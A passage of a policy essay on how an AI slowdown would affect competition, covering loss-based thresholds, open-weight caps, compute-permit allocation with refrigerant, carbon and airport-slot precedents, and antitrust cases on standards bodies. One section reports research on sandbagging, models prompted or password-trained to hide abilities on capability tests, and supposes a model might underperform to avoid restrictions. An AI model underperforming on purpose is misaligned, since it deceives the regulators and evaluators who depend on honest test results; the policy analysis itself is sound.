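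凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives his evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warns that a company could change how it trains a model to make its loss look worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns some tokens zero probability, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

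Limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks on which models earn rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each, and used a linear regression to predict each reasoning model's Epoch score from that perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. A limit would therefore slow progress by about half at most. It could easily do less, because companies that cannot improve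 pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed models, but his independent data support Kaplan's main objection.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants more attention to how much development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. These measures are more closely tied to the danger than loss is, but are much harder to standardise.

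### Who gains from the choice of measure

A measure that looks technical can favour one company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. A company that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens reports a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 1,625 reports 0.8. The second company would reach any fixed limit on loss per token sooner with an equally good model. Regulators could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

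So Anthropic had a commercial reason to dislike a simple version of OpenAI's proposal. This does not undermine Kaplan's main evidence, which compares OpenAI's models with one another. Anthropic also has a reason to like a limit on pretraining, because the limit would not restrict Anthropic's large stock of reinforcement learning environments. A newcomer could catch up in pretraining under such a limit, but competition would by then have moved to reinforcement learning, where the incumbents would have years of practice.

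OpenAI's published figures come from a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which other companies cannot use to check their models. Ivanov found that the choice between code and ordinary web text made little difference to his results, but a regulator would still do better to choose the text itself and keep it secret, because a company that helps choose the test can also train for it.

### Thresholds that go out of date

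A fixed compute threshold can quickly become too strict or too loose. When European lawmakers agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, few models other than GPT-4 had reached it, but dozens had by 2025.

Perplexity is no more stable. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI would have taken more than two years at the old rate to reach a limit set 0.05 below its best model's log-perplexity, but would take less than four months at the new rate.

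Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that during the slow period, the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, perplexity barely changed although the models became far more capable. A perplexity limit set in 2023 might have had no effect in all that time. Both the fast and slow rates are uncertain, because OpenAI's set of test text is small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

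An agency can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can, but each revision gives incumbents another chance to lobby. A company just above the threshold wants it raised, while a company far above it may want it lowered so that more of its rivals must comply. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by setting a formula for revisions in advance and requiring the agency to publish its reasons whenever it departs from the formula.

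### Deliberate underperformance

Companies usually want high test scores, so the normal safeguards against cheating are designed to prevent inflated scores. Lifland and colleagues, for example, recommend including private benchmarks in the index so that developers cannot train for them. But under a slowdown, a company near the threshold wants a low score. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent it from getting one on purpose, since a model can do badly on a test it has never seen.

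Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that it is technically easy to make a model underperform on capability tests. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while performing normally on general ones, and trained other models to hide an ability until the user typed a password. A model might also underperform without instructions from its developer if it recognises the test and has some reason to avoid restrictions.

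Deception about a model's performance is hard to keep up when the model is on sale. Customers pay for performance, so an evaluator can compare the official result with what they receive. Evaluators can't make that comparison for models that a company uses only internally, which matter most if the aim is to slow automated research. For these models, they would need access to training records and employees as well as to the model.

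### Exempting small developers

Exempting small developers keeps compliance costs from deterring new entrants, but an exemption based on size alone could cover some frontier models. If a small firm can copy an incumbent's model for $8 million and get almost the same capability, the copy would be exempt. Incumbents would then have less reason to comply, since customers could switch to the unregulated copy, and dangerous abilities would spread despite the rules.

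Amodei would base the exemption on capability. In a July post for Anthropic, he supported mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models" and praised industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Forkast, a trade publication, objected that compliance would be expensive and favour incumbents. For most start-ups the objection is wrong, because their models would be far below the threshold. It is stronger for a start-up close to the frontier, which would face the same tests as Google with far less money.

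Lawmakers can deal with that start-up without exempting it by basing the limit on a model's capability, and using the developer's size only to set who pays for the tests and how much paperwork it must file. An index can estimate a model's capability from only some of the index's benchmarks, so an agency could first give small developers' models a short, cheap test. If the threshold were 155 and scores were uncertain by about 7 points, only models that scored above 148 would need the full examination. In the example, the copier's model would need it, but the laggard's would not.

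A size threshold can also weaken competition, because a start-up approaching $500 million in revenue can avoid the extra duties by selling itself to an incumbent that already meets them. Duties that increase gradually would give it less reason to sell.

### Whether a cap would ban open-weight models

A capability cap does not restrict how a developer releases its models, so a company could publish the weights of any model below the cap. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or stop someone from removing its safeguards. A law that required developers to do any of these things would in effect ban open-weight release.

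Even a simple cap is harder on open-weight models, because other people can keep improving them after release. Suppose the cap is 165 and a developer publishes a model that scores 160. If outsiders raised its score by 6.9 points a year, the rate Ivanov found for models of equal perplexity, it would pass the cap in about nine months. That rate comes from comparing different models, so it may not apply to a single one. Still, a careful regulator would probably set a lower cap for open release.

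During a slowdown, an open-weight model just below the leader's level may be the strongest check on what incumbents can charge, since anyone with the hardware can run it. A wider margin between the two caps would weaken that check. A government could narrow the margin for a developer that showed its model was hard to improve in dangerous ways.

The argument about open weights intensified in July after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter opposing restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

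Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter, including its claim that open weights strengthen competition. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He wants tests to determine how much risk an open model adds.

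Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, criticised Amodei's views at a conference in Paris in June 2025, arguing that developers who want AI to be safe should build it in the open, where others can examine it. Openness helps people find flaws, but it doesn't resolve Amodei's concern about dangerous flaws found in models that nobody can recall. Huang also has a commercial interest in openness, since every company that runs its own open-weight model needs chips.

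### If every company published its research

In Gan's model, if every company published all its capability findings at once, the companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone requiring it.

With full publication, a company's discoveries advance every company equally, so it cannot get ahead. Its work also contributes only a fraction of the total progress and the same fraction of the total danger, so it makes the same tradeoff as an industry deciding together. In the three-company case, research falls to 0.06% of compute. If companies no longer competed for the lead but kept their research private, research would fall only to 0.33%.

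Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. Companies publish late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. In Gan's formula for the contest, a three-month head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.25, so the delay alone restores some of the reason to race.

The result also has little bearing on open weights. Publishing a research finding lets another company with enough chips build a model, whereas publishing weights gives everyone a finished model. Gan's calculation includes the danger of loss of control but not the separate danger of misuse by the public. Real companies might also struggle to raise money for research they had to give away.

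For entrants, though, publication would be close to the best possible slowdown rule. They would start with everything the incumbents knew and would lack only the chips to use it. A government could apply this in part by requiring incumbents to publish older findings that add little danger while keeping the most recent ones confidential.

### Foreign developers and the lead over China

American law can be enforced against a foreign company that sells its models in the United States, but much less easily against one that trains a model in China and publishes the weights online. Amodei concedes that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on a narrow danger such as biological weapons because they threaten China too.

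Lifland and colleagues argue that a purely American slowdown would also slow China down, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. How much it would slow them depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If an American leader with a six-month lead stopped, a Chinese developer that did all its own research would catch up in six months and then pull ahead. A developer that relied on new American work for half its progress would need twelve months to catch up, and one that relied on it for all its progress would never pass the leader.

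Nobody outside the companies involved knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese developers' progress. Amodei believes that it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. In another essay, Anthropic says they are close because of talent and loopholes in export controls as well as distillation, and talented researchers would keep working during an American slowdown. The AI Futures Project is probably right about the direction of the effect, but planning a long domestic freeze around it would be rash.

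Amodei would protect the lead in other ways, chiefly by keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation. He thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Huang disagrees about the chips. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure, saying they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. If he is right, the lead will be harder to defend and a domestic slowdown will have to be shorter. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, because Nvidia would like to sell chips to China and Anthropic competes with the companies that would buy them.

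Chinese open-weight models also matter for competition within the United States, because during a domestic slowdown they could be the main rivals that the law does not restrain. Banning them while slowing American entrants would harm competition much more than either measure alone, since customers would have only the incumbents to choose from. Amodei himself wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models "would protect US AI companies from competition" and do nothing about misuse, because criminals would ignore it.

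The government could instead test these models and let American companies use any that fall below the cap. That works until a Chinese model exceeds the cap. Officials would then have to bar American businesses from using it, which protects the incumbents, or raise the cap for everyone, which ends the slowdown at that level. An international agreement would be the only way to avoid that choice, and Lifland and colleagues recommend turning domestic limits into one as early as possible.

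## Sharing out limited permissions between established firms and newcomers

Most of the limits discussed so far apply to each company separately, such as a rule that each developer may spend at most 5% of its own compute on capability research. A slowdown could instead cap the whole industry's training compute, or its number of large training runs each year. The government would then have to decide how to divide the total among companies, and any permission it gave to an established company would be unavailable to newcomers.

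The AI Futures Project has proposed an international plan for the 2030s that would cap growth in the production of computing power at fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the plan, cites an American limit equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips in 2032. Governments would auction permits, which buyers could resell. The public would receive the proceeds as a dividend, but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a narrow group of owners would still hold the computing power.

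A scarce permission is valuable even when the government gives it away, because the holder can sell it or charge customers more for products made under it. The EU plans to give companies 400 million carbon allowances between 2028 and 2031, according to S&P Global. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* values this programme at about €30 billion, or €75 an allowance. A company given free permission to train frontier models would likewise receive something valuable.

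### Five ways to divide the total

Suppose a law caps frontier training at 10^28 FLOP a year and divides that total into 100 units. Before the law, the largest company did 50% of all frontier training, the second 30% and the third 20%. A newcomer has investors and researchers but has never trained a large model. Assume it can get the chips it needs, since access to chips is a separate problem.

The leader wants 60 units and would pay up to $50 million for each. The second company would pay up to $40 million each for 30 units, the newcomer $30 million each for 20, and the third company $25 million each for 20. If they all bid honestly in a single-price auction, the leader and the second company get all the units they want, the newcomer gets the last 10, and the price is $30 million, which makes the whole allowance worth $3 billion.

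| Method | Leader | Second company | Third company | Newcomer | Who receives the $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | The three established companies |
| Past use with a 10% reserve | 45 | 27 | 18 | 10 | Established companies $2.7 billion, newcomer $0.3 billion |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | $750 million each |
| Lottery for ten blocks of 10 units | 25 on average | 25 on average | 25 on average | 25 on average | The winners |
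| Auction | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | The government |

Allocating permissions by past use, a form of grandfathering, disrupts existing businesses least, so the companies with most to lose will usually accept it. But it favors them for having been first. It also rewards companies that rush to train more before the law takes effect, which would be a terrible way to start a slowdown. If the leader doubled its training in the year that officials used as a baseline, while its competitors' training stayed the same, its share would rise from 50% to 67%.

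Equal shares and lotteries give companies a reason to register more entities. If the leader registered six subsidiaries as separate developers, it would control seven of the ten participants and receive 70 units under equal shares, or an average of 70 in a lottery. A reserve for newcomers has the same weakness, since an incumbent can set up a new company to claim from it.

With an auction, nobody has to judge who deserves a permission, and the public receives the scarcity value. However, the newcomer must find $300 million before it can train anything, while the incumbents can pay out of revenue. The government could let small bidders pay in instalments, but it would carry the loss if they failed.

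### Resale, hoarding and runs that are too small

If companies can trade freely and only want units for training, how the units are first divided doesn't affect who trains. If units are allocated by past use, the third company sells 10 to the leader and 10 to the newcomer, because both value them more than the third company does. This leaves the four companies with 60, 30, 0 and 10 units, the same as in the auction. With the reserve, the third company sells 15 units to the leader and 3 to the second company, with the same result. The reserve only saves the newcomer the $300 million it would otherwise have paid for its units.

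An incumbent may also want units to keep them from a rival. Suppose the newcomer's entry would cost the leader $500 million in profit. In the auction, the leader can bid slightly more than $30 million each for the last 10 units, spend about $300 million and leave them unused. The leader then holds 70 units and the newcomer none. Reserving 10 units for newcomers doesn't prevent this if newcomers can sell them. The leader could offer $400 million for the reserved units, which are worth only $300 million to the newcomer. Both firms would be better off, but customers would have one fewer firm to choose from.

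A ceiling of 60 units per company would stop the leader from buying the newcomer's share. A rule that companies must use their units or lose them is weaker, because the leader could use up the extra units on a pointless training run. The most direct way to protect the reserve is to let newcomers sell only to other newcomers. A failing start-up could then recover some money without handing its place to an incumbent.

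Training runs also have a minimum useful size. Suppose a competitive model takes 30 units. When permissions are allocated by past use, both the leader and the second company can train one. The 10% reserve cuts the second company to 27 units and gives the newcomer 10. Unless companies can trade units, this leaves only the leader able to train a competitive model, even though the reserve was meant to add a competitor. If units did not expire, the newcomer could save its 10 a year and train in the third year, but saving would also make hoarding easier.

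Helping newcomers is much easier under a cap that grows, because established companies don't have to give up any of their units. If the total rose from 100 units to 400 in a year, the fourfold growth in the AI Futures Project's plan, the established companies could keep their 50, 30 and 20 units while the government auctioned the other 300.

### Refrigerants

The closest American precedent is the phasedown of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 requires the country to cut their production and consumption by 85% by 2036. Companies need allowances to make or import HFCs, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues them every year.

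The federal regulation *Allocation of calendar-year consumption allowances* (eCFR) averages each company's three highest years of hydrofluorocarbon consumption between 2011 and 2019, then divides the allowances in proportion to those averages. Since those years came before the AIM Act, no company could import more of the gas to win a larger share. An AI law could copy this formula, but its baseline would have to be far more recent, because a developer's position three years ago is a poor guide to its position today.

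For 2022 and 2023, the government set aside up to 7.5 million consumption allowances a year, 2.7% of the 2022 total, for newcomers, small importers missing from its records and certain special users. According to eCFR's *Set-aside of application-specific allowances, production allowances, and consumption allowances*, a new importer could receive at most 200,000 allowances and could not sell them. It also could not have any ownership or family tie to another holder, or have had a corporate affiliation with one in the previous five years.

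EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)* lists 38 newcomers that received ordinary consumption allowances from the reserve in 2022. Each received at most about 0.07% of the national total, and together they received about 2.5%. Officials divided the rest of the reserve among the established holders. From 2024, the newcomers were part of the main pool and could sell their allowances.

The reserve has barely changed the market. The six largest holders had 81% of general consumption allowances in 2022, and the same six have 80% in 2026, based on the shares in EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). A typical newcomer still has 0.07%. Many newcomers sold their allowances once they were allowed to. The transfer records in EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026) show that 8 of the 38 transferred at least 99% of their allowances in 2024, and 12 did so in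 2025. Some of these companies may have paid others to import for them, and low refrigerant prices in 2024 gave them less reason to import. But the agency also knows of holders that have left the business and transfer their allowances just to make money.

A few newcomers did grow. Cross World Group, which started with the maximum grant, bought more allowances and in 2025 imported more than twice its allocation. The most striking growth was at First Continental International, a small established importer outside the reserve that held 0.3% of allowances in 2022. By buying from others, it imported seven times its allocation in 2025, about 1.9% of the national limit. Trading allowances can therefore help small companies expand, although it also lets them leave with a profit.

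The HFC rules discourage hoarding because unused allowances expire at the end of the year. They also discourage trade slightly, because a seller gives up an extra 5% of the amount it transfers (*EPA Issues HFC Refrigerant Allowances for 2022*, in the trade publication ACHR News). An allowance is not a property right (EPA 2025), which makes it easier for the government to shrink or end the scheme. An AI law would need the same provision, or incumbents might demand compensation when the slowdown ended.

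### Carbon allowances in Europe

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, caps emissions from power stations, factories and some transport. Governments auction many of the allowances and give others to industry for free. The EU also keeps a new entrants' reserve of free allowances for new plants and for existing plants that expand substantially.

A "new entrant" here means a new plant, so a steel company that has dominated its market for decades can draw on the reserve when it builds another steelworks. This makes sense for climate policy, because it treats new and old plants alike, but it does little to bring in new companies. If an AI reserve used the same definition, an incumbent could draw on it for each new data centre.

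The free allocation is large and has been hard to end. The European Commission counts 9.23 billion free allowances from 2013 to 2025, including those from the reserve. A 2026 proposal would continue free allocation through 2040, according to ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets. From 2031, companies would get 80% of their free allowances once officials approved a plan to cut emissions, and the other 20% only after showing results. An AI law could similarly make some free permissions depend on safety work.

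The reserve still held 486 million allowances in August 2026, according to the *EU ETS review* (2026) by Sandbag, a climate research group. That is far more than newcomers have needed lately, probably because few companies want to build heavy industry in Europe. Sandbag expects the unused allowances to reach the market eventually. The planned giveaway of 400 million allowances would draw partly on this reserve and serve eligible companies in the order they apply, which favours those with investment projects ready. Leftover refrigerant allowances also went to established companies. To keep a reserve for newcomers, a law would have to carry unused units over to the next year's newcomers.

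There is no good evidence that the European reserve created lasting competitors. It may have kept the cap from putting new plants at a disadvantage, which is a more modest but useful aim.

### Airport slots

A slot is permission to take off or land at a crowded airport at a particular time. Under the EU rules described by the European Commission (2011), an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time keeps it for the same season next year. Slots that airlines lose or give up go into a pool with any new ones, and newcomers get priority for half of the pool. An airline generally counts as a newcomer only if it would hold fewer than five slots at the airport that day.

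Half of the pool can be very few slots, because established airlines rarely give up valuable ones. At London Heathrow, newcomers received 48.4% of pool slots between 2006 and 2010, according to the European Commission's *Annexes 12-21 to the Impact Assessment* (2012). This was only 0.4% of all slots, because airlines already held 99.1% by historic right or had bought them from others. The slots were also at poor times. The Brazilian airline TAM used the newcomer rule to start a daily flight to London in 2006, but had to leave Brazil around midnight to land in the afternoon. The route survived, and TAM later moved to a larger aircraft.

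The limit of five slots keeps newcomers small, because an airline loses its priority just as it starts to become a serious competitor. At Paris Orly, easyJet, which was trying to challenge Air France, received only 14% of the pool slots handed out from 2002 to 2010, while airlines that later went bankrupt or lost their licences received 29%. Apart from easyJet and the Air France group, the average recipient got enough slots for 2.2 flights a day. Air France and its subsidiaries still held 52% of the airport's slots in 2010.

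Newcomers expanded far more at London Gatwick, where 39% of slots changed hands between 2007 and 2010. The newcomer rule accounted for only about 2% of slots. British Airways cut its flights, and easyJet bought GB Airways along with its slots. EasyJet had also used the newcomer rule extensively at congested airports, which may have helped it grow large enough to buy GB Airways. As with refrigerants, though, a company grew mainly by acquiring permissions that others already held.

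An airline can meet the use requirement by flying nearly empty planes, which wastes fuel and keeps rivals out. Suspending the requirement is also risky. After the EU relaxed it during the Covid-19 pandemic, ACI Europe, the airports' association, warned that established airlines could strengthen their hold on slots at the expense of newcomers. The EU had tried to offset that risk by widening the definition of a newcomer.

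An AI reserve would work better with a few large permissions than with many small ones. If ten newcomers shared the 10 units in the example, each would have one, far too little for a competitive model. Officials would have to choose between applicants, perhaps by auctioning the reserved units among newcomers only. A successful newcomer should keep its permission as it grows and be able to buy more, up to the same ceiling as every other firm.

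### Whether dangerous AI resembles pollution

Trading works well for carbon dioxide because the harm depends on total emissions. If one factory emits a tonne more and another a tonne less, the climate is no worse off. In the AI example, trade raises the leader from 50 units to 60. The total stays at 100, but the largest possible training run grows by 20%. If the danger comes from the most capable model in existence, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the trade increases the danger without breaking the cap.

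In Gan's model, each company adds its own danger, so the number of companies training frontier models also matters. A cap on total compute controls neither that number nor the size of the largest model. Also, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, a unit of compute becomes more dangerous over time, because developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount.

As a partial solution, Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests weighting permits by risk, which would give developers a financial reason to make their models safer. The refrigerant scheme already does something similar by requiring more allowances for gases that warm the climate more. But nobody can yet measure a model's danger as accurately as scientists can measure a gas's effect on the climate. A rich company could also buy enough permits for an extremely dangerous model.

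*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) avoids the difficulty by limiting a different activity, running models for consumers. It would issue tradable allowances for this, mainly to make AI more energy-efficient, and small companies could sell the ones they didn't need. Electricity use adds up across companies as emissions do, so the analogy with emissions trading holds. But the scheme deliberately leaves out training, so it would do little to slow frontier development.

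A slowdown aimed at a single dangerous model needs a ceiling on each model. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets one by banning AI systems above a certain amount of compute. Every developer can build up to that ceiling, so officials have no permissions to divide among them. A total cap on research experiments could still be useful alongside the ceiling. If discoveries leak between companies, each company's experiments bring dangerous models closer for all of them, so the total matters, as it does with emissions.

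A separate limit for each company also leaves less room for favouritism. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown based on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government could not use it to punish one it disliked. This holds for their percentage limits, but not for permissions that officials hand out. The refrigerant scheme led to a lawsuit over who should make such decisions. The losing side objected in NCLA's *Choice Refrigerants v. EPA Petition for Rehearing en Banc or Panel Rehearing* (2025) that Congress had given the agency too little guidance for dividing up a multibillion-dollar market. The judges had disagreed, but the objection has more force for AI, where the same officials may also depend on the leading companies for advice. If Congress does create a total cap, it should write the allocation formula into the law and have the agency apply it.

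## Who writes and applies the safety tests

A developer that has permission to train a model may still have to pass a safety test before selling it. Whoever controls that test can shut out a competitor without changing the limit on capability or compute.

Suppose a law caps every company's models at the same level and also requires that people be able to monitor them. If the test for monitoring accepts only models that write out their reasoning in readable text, a start-up's model that works differently will fail, even if it is easier to control. A test can also require data or staff that only incumbents have, such as a year of records from real users or a large security team. Each requirement may have a good safety reason, so outsiders will struggle to tell which ones mainly protect incumbents.

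A specialist consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Three Supreme Court cases show how companies have done this or been accused of it.

### Gas burners, boilers and plastic pipes

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. It applied twice for the American Gas Association's seal of approval and failed to get it both times. The company claimed that competitors influenced the association's tests, and that gas suppliers in the association refused to provide gas for burners without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the case, partly because they saw no harm to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), because nobody can sell a burner to customers who cannot get gas for it. The Court did not decide whether the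 allegations were true.

The refusal to supply gas made the seal far more powerful than ordinary advice to buyers. The equivalent in AI would be cloud companies agreeing not to run any model that failed an industry test. Some of those companies, such as Google, also develop frontier models.

The boiler case involved a more elaborate scheme. Boilers can explode if the water runs low, so the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 states had adopted, required a device that cuts off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a device that included a time delay.

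John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay complied. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote in reply that a delay gave no positive assurance of safety. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

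The Court held ASME liable because Hardin had acted with its apparent authority and because ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse. The ruling came 11 years after the letter, and by then Hydrolevel had sold all its assets, apart from the lawsuit, for salvage value.

In the third case, steel companies won a vote by bringing in their own voters. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities copy into law. In 1980 a manufacturer asked it to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings, and an expert panel agreed. Before the members voted, steel companies recruited 230 people to join and paid more than $100,000 for their fees and attendance. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies to tell them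 how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and without the 230 recruits it would have passed by 390 to 164.

Companies may lobby jointly for laws that hurt their rivals. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that influencing a code that governments copy was a form of lobbying. The majority rejected this defence for a company that has a financial stake in the outcome and helps to make the decision in a private standards body. A jury had awarded Indian Head, a plastic manufacturer, $3.8 million for sales it lost because of the code's influence on the market. The award, which was then tripled, did not cover harm from governments adopting the code.

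The jury also found that Allied sincerely believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe, and there was some scientific reason to worry that it gave off toxic fumes in a fire. AI developers could likewise have both a real safety concern and a commercial reason to exclude a rival.

The *Allied Tube* ruling might not apply to an official AI standards body. The Court ruled as it did partly because no government had given the fire association any authority. If Congress delegates power to an AI body, the law should state whether companies that manipulate its tests remain liable.

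### What the 2004 act protects

After standards bodies complained that they could be sued over their members' conduct, Congress passed the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*. Under the act, courts must judge a standards body's work by the rule of reason. A body that notifies the antitrust agencies in time generally owes only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if it loses an antitrust suit.

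The protection covers only organisations whose procedures include openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. It does not cover fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging commercial information that the standard doesn't require.

The participating companies get no new protection. If the conduit case happened again, the association might owe only actual damages, while Allied Tube would still owe triple damages. An AI standards body could develop a voluntary test at lower legal risk, but developers who used it to exclude a rival, or agreed to stop work whenever a model failed, would still face the full legal risk. This division is sensible because the companies have the most to gain from a biased test.

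*Laws, Cases and Regulations* quotes a 1988 appeals court ruling that a trade association is not by its nature a "walking conspiracy", and that setting standards is a legitimate and useful function.

### Safeguards and how they fail

Open membership, though a safeguard, made it easy for the steel companies to pack the meeting. A fixed balance of votes would have stopped them. If developers, customers, safety researchers and the public each held a quarter of the votes, a company could not change the result by bringing 230 supporters. Smaller developers should also choose some of the developers' representatives, so that the incumbents don't speak for the whole industry.

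A standards body should tell a company when it is judging that company's product, and publish its reasons. Hydrolevel learned of ASME's letter months later, from a former customer. Published reasons would also have exposed a flaw in Hardin's answer. The code required the device to cut off the fuel by the time the water fell to a certain level, and a device with a delay could do that if the installer placed it high enough.

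The boiler code was already a performance test, since it specified a result and let manufacturers choose the method. Hardin's interpretation turned it into a ban on one method. An AI law that specifies only results would help newcomers, but incumbents could turn it into a similar ban if they controlled its interpretation.

An appeal does little good if the people who made the decision also hear the appeal, or if those who hear it consider only procedure. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to the subcommittee, which James chaired by then, and he suggested a warning paragraph for the reply. The plastic manufacturer appealed to the fire association's board, which refused to act because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them. A body that writes or applies AI safety tests needs outside judges who can examine the evidence and bar members with a stake in the outcome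 from deciding.

Patents create another risk, because a standard can force every company to use a technology that one of them has patented. If a test required a patented way of watermarking AI-generated images, the owner could charge its rivals very high fees. The standards body should require owners to promise licences on fair terms before it adopts their technology. A patent licence may not be enough, though, if the method also depends on secret code or data.

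These safeguards take time. The fire association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. It could have used an emergency procedure to change the code sooner, but decided the matter was not urgent enough. Standards bodies typically revise a standard every three to five years, by which time a frontier model would be long out of date. The number of inquiries is also a problem. The dissent in *Hydrolevel* noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 a year about the boiler code alone, so a full committee could hardly have debated each one.

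If developers must wait for the testing body to agree on a test before releasing a model, an incumbent can protect itself from newcomers by prolonging the argument. Delay helps newcomers if developers may release a model unless the body finds a specific danger, but it can also expose the public to unsafe models. While the body works toward agreement, it could use a provisional test written by its own staff, with an expiry date.

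### Hassabis's standards body

In July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded regulator that would have great power over who may compete. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The new regulator would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, develop safety tests and update them perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

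Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA. Sacks thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation, which is a little surprising because he was so worried about regulatory capture and the leading developers would pay for most of the body.

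Several details are good for entrants. Models below the frontier would be exempt, whoever made them, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would eventually write secret tests without the developers' help.

Hassabis does not explain how many votes each group would have or how a company could appeal. The first tests would be developed in consultation with frontier developers, who could prepare for them before anyone else. The body could reduce that advantage by sending draft requirements to every interested developer at the same time and keeping the test questions from all of them.

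Some of the tests he suggests would also require particular methods, such as watermarking images and having models produce readable reasoning. Readable reasoning helps detect deception, so dropping that requirement altogether would be a mistake. The body could instead let a developer show that another method reveals as much.

FINRA's record is a reason for caution. Kahn reports complaints that it favours the brokerage firms that fund it, and that its fines are too low to deter large firms. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms identified at least 13 candidates. This suggests that FINRA is too lenient, but not that it keeps new brokers out. A similar body for AI could still harm entrants if it were lenient with its existing members and strict with everyone else.

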